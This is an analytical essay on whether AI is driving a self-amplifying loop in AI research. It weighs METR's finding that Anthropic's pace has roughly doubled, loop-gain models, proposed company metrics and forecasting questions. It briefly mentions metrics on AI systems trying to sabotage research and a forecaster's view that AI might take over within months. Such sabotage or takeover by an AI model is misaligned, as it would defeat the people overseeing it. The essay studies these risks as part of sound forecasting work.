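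*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, this counts against the view that a shortage of experimental compute is about to stop the loop. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

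### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

The Anthropic Institute has published figures on how much code each contributor merges per day. Compared with the average for 2021 to 2024, the amount was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what an eightfold rise implies about research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking, writing and discussing results, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the simplest model, the researcher's uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

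This number turns out to depend very little on how easily code can replace other work, which Kwa measures with an elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. If code could not replace other work at all (an elasticity of zero), code output could at most double, so that case is impossible here.

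The bigger problem is that the average line of code may be less valuable than before. AI probably speeds up routine coding more than coding where mistakes are serious, and allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate was very imprecise. If that applies at Anthropic, code output has risen about 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines, and the uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1.

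Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa describes colleagues using AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. In a reply to Kwa, a reader describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, which rises to 3.2 if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast. Some others at METR disagree with the analysis.

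A researcher's uplift is still not the same as the pace of research, which also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher's uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. So producing eight times as much code could plausibly make research a little less than twice as fast. METR found a result close to this a few months later by a different method.

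OpenAI's most striking internal figure also measures effort rather than results. The share of its research computing power used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it couldn't grow that fast for another six months. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI finds AI labour valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster the company's models are improving or how many experiments the company gave up to free the chips.

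### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

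In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

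METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its May 2026 review of the company's previous risk report, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small and badly designed staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before full automation.

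Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment of Mythos 5.2 covers a single model, while the statement to investors is about where the research is going.

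Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast. The company chose its threshold, a factor of two, as a warning line. This threshold differs from the critical point, because nothing special happens to the feedback loop when the pace goes from 1.97 to 2.

### Longer tasks, weaker judgment

METR's time-horizon measure includes other companies' models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the measure with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that time horizons doubled every four months on the original plot and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

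Doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about an earlier update in 2026, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It argued that growth sped up because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of their computing budgets.

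Growth was still exponential in November, so the slowdown doesn't seem to have arrived, but there is no clear sign of further acceleration either. This is some evidence against strong compounding during 2026, since a self-amplifying loop should shorten the doubling time. The evidence isn't strong, because METR had changed its set of tasks and public models trail the ones companies use internally.

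METR also tried tasks that need more judgment, and the models did much worse. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the view that judgment will be the last bottleneck in AI research. AECI wouldn't show such a bottleneck directly, because it mostly measures performance on well-specified tasks.

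### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, thinks it points to much faster progress than most outside researchers expected. She infers from the doubled pace how much AI must be helping each researcher.

AI capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. It must improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally to progress, and 2.5 times as fast if efficiency used to contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

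Better algorithms in turn depend on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour uplift must be higher still to keep the same pace. Cotra suggests the uplift may now be about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold on average.

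The last step is that the speedup compounds. If AI now makes researchers ten times as fast, they will produce better AI sooner, which will make them faster again. Cotra writes that a "naive" extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

A hypothetical rule shows how a doubled pace can lead to such a short forecast. Suppose the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Starting at twice the old pace, the first two years' worth takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and so on. An unlimited number would fit into two years. Other methods give somewhat longer forecasts. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads and found that research could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of 2027.

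Cotra's estimate of the uplift depends heavily on the speed-up it starts from. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included all developers, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the same method gives an uplift of only about 2.2 to 2.7, close to Kwa's 2.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The agreement with the staff polls is also weaker evidence than it looks. Brinsa explains that employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR trial, which Kwa cites, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about an earlier survey at Anthropic, including what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it.

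Cotra's calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute. If the true value is lower, the next tenfold increase in labour could bring much less than the last one. Training times also limit how quickly improvements can compound.

The most important gap is between the last two steps. If the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double the old rate, the pace will fall back if the uplift grows too slowly. Cotra's calculation doesn't show that better AI will raise the uplift fast enough. That depends on loop gain, which can't be inferred from a single estimate of the pace.

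Still, people who expected little acceleration have been wrong so far. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

### How a loop below the critical point can double the pace

Below the critical point, feedback multiplies the pace of progress much as it multiplied fissions in Fermi's pile. If people and chips keep growing as before and loop gain stays at G, the pace eventually settles at

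1/(1 − G)

times what it would be without feedback, so a loop gain of 0.5 doubles it. A loop gain of 0.29 is enough to make progress 1.4 times as fast, 0.47 to make it 1.9 times as fast, and 0.67 to make it three times as fast. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which puts loop gain at 0.56, would make it about 2.3 times as fast.

So METR's whole range of estimates is compatible with a loop that isn't self-amplifying, but also with one that is, because a pace rising from 1 to 10 has to pass through 2. METR's evidence makes it likely that the feedback is real and already substantial, but it doesn't show which side of the critical point Anthropic is on.

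Growing inputs keep the pace of progress high when loop gain is below one, and inputs have been growing very fast. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. According to METR, growth in training compute hasn't sped up, but even steady growth keeps feeding the loop, and companies also use chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has $895.4 billion of computing commitments. Some of that money exists only because AI has improved, so it belongs to the wider, slower loop that runs through income and investment.

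Revenue can be a misleading test of compounding. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold, which would have happened even if neither company's growth had sped up.

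### Separating a one-time rise from compounding

METR compares average progress before October 2025 with average progress since. This comparison can show that the pace rose, but not whether it is still rising. Finding that out would require measuring the pace again at several later dates.

The table shows what they might find in a simple model based on the Jones equation. The pace is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency relative to its old rate, and every row starts at 2. In the model, people and chips together grow threefold a year, the return to research is 1, and improvements feed back immediately.

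| What happened | Pace at the start | After six months | After a year | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI doubled research output once | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Loop gain is 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop gain is 0.75 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Loop gain is 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | no limit |

A one-time rise in the pace of research should fade within about a year, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The pace at Anthropic seems to have stayed high for most of a year, which suggests that AI's help has kept growing. But a pace that keeps rising for another year wouldn't prove the loop is self-amplifying, since this also happens with a loop gain of 0.75.

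After six months, the last three rows would be hard to tell apart, because AECI is imprecise and METR's current interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. After a year, the bottom row should stand out if the inputs, people and chips, kept growing at the same rate. If they started growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, a loop with a gain of 0.5 would eventually settle at a pace of 4 instead of 2, the same pace as a loop with a gain of 0.75 and threefold growth.

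To show compounding, the data would therefore have to show progress speeding up over several generations of models by more than growth in staff, experimental compute and training compute can explain. Each improvement in AI would also have to add at least as much to later progress as the one before, even as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic has some of the necessary figures, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw but couldn't publish.

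## What forecasters can observe to tell the two apart

People who expect a sharp threshold and people who expect gradual automation both predict that AI will keep improving quickly, so rapid improvement doesn't favour either view. They disagree about how much each improvement adds to the next. Forecasters can look for signs of how large this effect is, though AI companies hold most of the relevant data.

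### Why a steep capability curve settles little

In the simplified equation dA/dt = A^φ, the loop is fading if φ is 0.9 and self-amplifying if φ is 1.1. After a 100-fold improvement in A, the proportional growth rate is 0.63 times its starting value in the fading case and 1.58 times in the self-amplifying case.

This difference takes years to build up. If efficiency initially grows threefold a year, then after one year it is growing about 2.7-fold a year in the fading loop and 3.4-fold in the self-amplifying one. Measurement error can easily hide a gap of that size. The gap would take about two years and eight months to become as large as the one between the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates of recent efficiency growth.

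AI progress can also speed up without any help from AI, because a new method can raise the pace for a while even if people did all the research behind it. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The cause seems to have been reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

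In spring 2026, Todd considered why Claude Mythos had made about six months' worth of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index. Each possible explanation leads to a different expectation about later models:

- **It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.** Progress should then return to the old trend.
- **Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training compute.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Progress should slow unless training runs keep growing as fast.
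- **AI was learning general skills for working independently.** Progress on long tasks should keep accelerating, but other abilities might not.
- **AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.** Research should keep speeding up as the models improve.

Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of a large training run. Forecasters couldn't determine the cause from the jump alone, and also needed to see the next few models and know what had gone into making them.

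### Six signs to look for

Burtsev argues that researchers should measure the feedback directly and lists quantities such as cycle time and how much laboratories learn from one another. The table lists six signs based on these quantities. "Gradual" here means that AI does more and more of the research but loop gain stays below one.

| What to measure | If the loop is self-amplifying | If automation is gradual | What could mislead | Do the data exist? |
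| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of progress per unit of people and compute, across successive models | Rises | Falls, because AI's help doesn't make up for rising difficulty | A new training method can raise it for a while | Partly, inside companies |
| Extra research output per step of capability | Above about 15% per ECI point, on current estimates | Below that level, even if it is rising | Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them | Only staff surveys and rough estimates |
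| Share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model | Stays high as AI makes more of them | May fall as testing and review fail to keep up | Trivial improvements count as much as important ones | No published figures |
| Cycle time | Probably shrinks, though it doesn't have to | Probably stays at several months | Companies can release models more often without developing them faster | Release dates are public, but development times mostly aren't |
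| Cost of the next equal gain | Falls with each new model | Rises once AI has found the easy gains | A small test problem may run out of gains before real research does | Only for small public tests |
| Spread between laboratories | Widens, unless laboratories share their improvements | Stays about the same or narrows | Differences in chips, and unreleased models | Yes, for released models |

If AI passes the critical point smoothly, these signs will shift slowly from the "gradual" column to the "self-amplifying" one, and they may not all shift at once.

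The measure in the first row comes closest to a direct test. In the Jones equation, the pace of progress is the percentage growth rate of efficiency. Suppose people and chips together triple over a year. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ is 1), loop gain is above one only if the pace more than triples. If λ is 0.5, the pace only has to rise more than 1.7-fold. A doubled pace, such as METR estimated at Anthropic, could be on either side of the critical point, depending on λ.

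Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure how much research output rises with each step of capability. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were only one ECI point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 15% gain from the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, which is hard when research projects vary so much. If the models were five points apart, the gains would compound to 101% and 54%, and the trial would need roughly one twenty-fifth as many projects. The company would also have to assign the projects, because teams with the older model might otherwise avoid the tasks it handles badly.

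Counting improvements can be misleading. Suppose AI contributes 95 changes to the next model that each make it 0.1% more efficient, while people contribute five that each make it 5% more efficient. AI makes 95% of the changes but accounts for only about 28% of the gain. A company would have to record how much each change helped as well as who made it.

METR's NanoGPT test, in which the agents soon got stuck, is a good starting point for measuring how much the next gain of the same size costs. If evaluators repeated it with each new generation of agents, they could see whether better agents get much further for the same money or stall at about the same point.

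The spread between laboratories is the hardest of the six to interpret. A leader six months ahead has software 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's when efficiency triples each year, and 3.2 times as efficient when it grows tenfold. The same six-month lead therefore produces a wider efficiency gap whenever the whole field speeds up, whatever the reason. A lead that also grew in months would be better evidence that the leader's own AI was helping it pull away. A small gap doesn't rule out self-amplification, because laboratories that share improvements can be jointly above the critical point.

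### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a different paper from the policy paper on intelligence explosions, propose 14 metrics. Four are only about oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and whether the company would catch them. The other ten help show how much research AI does or how fast it is progressing:

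- how well AI does on tests of research tasks
- how AI alone compares with people alone and with people using AI
- how much less computing power each year's AI needs to reach a fixed score
- how much staff say AI helps them
- how much AI contributes to major decisions, such as launching a training run
- how researchers divide their time, measured by tracking software
- how many researchers there are, and how widely their performance varies
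- how the company divides its computing power between training, experiments, its own AI workers and customers
- what share of research spending goes on computing power
- what AI may do without human approval

The spending share would be among the easiest measures to report, because companies already track research costs for budgets and taxes. But it can also rise when training runs get bigger or chips get more expensive, not only when AI replaces people. The number of researchers is also a poor guide. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable until AI can do the last tasks, so a company could keep hiring right up to full automation.

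None of the 14 metrics measures cycle time or how much laboratories learn from each other. They also don't directly measure how much extra research each step in capability brings, so loop gain could remain unknown even if companies reported all 14.

Cunningham and colleagues request data closer to what forecasters would need to calculate loop gain. They ask for the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers by seniority and role, and spending on experimental compute and on running AI researchers. They would also like companies to publish their total research spending, with an index of what researchers and computing power cost.

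The price index can substantially change the estimated return to research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company triples its research spending in a year, with a third going to staff and two-thirds to computing, while wages rise by 20%. If computing gets 30% cheaper, the company's research effort grows about 3.6-fold, but if computing gets 30% more expensive, it grows only about 2.4-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled that year, the return to research would be 0.86 in the first case and 1.27 in the second.

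Both price changes are realistic. Todd reports that the price of computing used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before spring 2026. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimates that each chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If such workers became as useful as office staff paid $50 an hour, companies would be willing to pay much more for chips.

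Chip prices are useful to outsiders because they are public and change quickly. A sustained rise would suggest that AI labour had become more valuable. But prices could also rise with loop gain well below one, for example because AI coding tools were popular with customers.

According to Mowshowitz, the internal data that METR saw at Anthropic included figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so at least one company already collects much of what forecasters need. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the most sensitive ones confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry-wide totals. Outside checks would also help, since a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

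### Which signs would come first

Tests of AI on research tasks should give the earliest warning, because a company can run them before it changes how it works. They don't show how much research will speed up, though, because real projects have vaguer goals and take longer. The next signs would probably appear inside the company, as each new model raised research output by more than the last and more of the AI's improvements passed testing. Faster growth in algorithmic efficiency would come later, because the improvements first have to go into a new model.

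Public benchmark scores, revenue and the spread between released models would be even later signals. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their own metrics describe automation that has already happened. Recognition can also lag well behind events. METR took nearly four months to publish its judgment that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A threshold at full automation would be especially easy to miss, because removing the last bottleneck might barely change these metrics. In the earlier example with infinitely fast AI, going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the pace of research but raises the share of work AI does by only one percentage point.

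Tracking the remaining human tasks one by one would therefore help. For instance, Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff whether AI's recommendations on major decisions go through without significant changes. If AI began to decide which large experiments to run, and its choices turned out as well as those of the best researchers, that would matter more than another rise in the share of code it writes.

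### How much one observation should change a forecast

A forecaster can decide in advance how much a piece of evidence should count. As an illustration, take someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the loop is self-amplifying. They then learn that progress per unit of people and compute has risen over three successive models. They think this would have a 60% chance of happening if the loop were self-amplifying and a 20% chance if it weren't, since a new training method could also cause it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

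0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

If progress per unit had failed to rise, the probability would have fallen to about 18%.

A steep capability curve should change the forecast much less. If the forecaster thinks such a curve has a 90% chance of appearing with a self-amplifying loop and an 80% chance without one, seeing it raises the probability of a loop only from 30% to about 33%.

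A second observation as strong as the first would raise the probability from 56% to 79%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two analyses of the same benchmark scores aren't independent, and neither are a company's forecast and a staff survey if both reflect the same impressions of a new model.

### What forecasters have predicted

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting ("experts") and ten "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same study. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress at least three times as fast as before.

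Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the training compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The surveyed experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

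Both groups' main forecasts now look low. The latest two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028. If the pace were already twice the old rate at the start of 2027, it would have to rise steadily to four times by the end of 2028 to average three times the old rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests at least one company may already have reached twice the old rate. The comparison may understate progress, because METR measured from March 2024, and Epoch AI thinks capabilities had begun to improve faster early that year. But the outcome is uncertain, and the survey was tiny.

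Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Claude has since taken on much more of Anthropic's research, which is consistent with the forecast but is little evidence of whether AI can do the hardest remaining tasks.

METR's findings about Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

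Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. They published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Christiano had always argued that a gradual takeoff could be fast, so this forecast doesn't mean he has adopted the threshold view. Many others remained sceptical.

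These revised forecasts shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, because the forecasters were responding to the same report. They also mostly concern when AI will reach some level of ability, rather than whether loop gain will exceed one.

Benchmark forecasts have the same weakness. Epoch AI compared predictions about AI progress in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with predictions from people who expected it later, and the two groups were about equally accurate. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what happens once AI does most of the research.

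Noisy measurements can also make it hard to tell who was right. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's true time horizon could have been close to the old record or already above 40 hours.

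### Writing a question that separates the views

Forecasters can't tell the two views apart by asking only about the pace of progress, even if the question sets a high bar. METR's pilot question could resolve "yes" because companies spent much more on chips. Feedback could also triple the pace with a loop gain of only 0.67, which is below the critical point. And if the loop were just above the critical point, progress could speed up too slowly for the question to resolve "yes" by 2029.

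Companies' own safety thresholds have similar problems. Anthropic's is mainly about pace. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which Chan and colleagues quote, if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company could cross either threshold with loop gain below one.

A better question would be:

> Before the end of 2028, will an outside evaluator with access to a leading AI company's internal data report that, over three successive generations of models, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rose each time by a larger factor than the company's combined staff and computing power did?

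People who expect a self-amplifying loop soon should give a "yes" a much higher probability than people who expect gradual automation. The answer could be "no" even in a self-amplifying loop if researchers duplicate each other's work, so a "yes" would be stronger evidence than a "no".

The question also needs detailed rules. In METR's pilot, some participants seem to have understood the main concepts differently even though METR and its partners had defined them carefully. The rules should specify what counts as a new generation, which tasks the evaluator uses to measure efficiency, and how to combine staff and computing power into one number. They should also require a difference larger than the likely measurement error, so that a small fluctuation doesn't decide the result.

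Companies might never release the data, so a low forecast could mean only that the forecaster expects them to keep it secret. One solution is to ask whether an evaluator will publish such a comparison and, as a separate question, what it will show if published. The second question would be void if nobody published one.

Forecasters could get an earlier answer from a trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues want. They could predict how much more progress research teams would make with a company's newest model than with one five ECI points lower. The critical difference is about twofold if algorithmic efficiency is growing threefold a year, but only about 1.4-fold if it is growing tenfold. Forecasters should therefore predict the size of the difference, so that the result would still be useful if estimates of efficiency growth changed.
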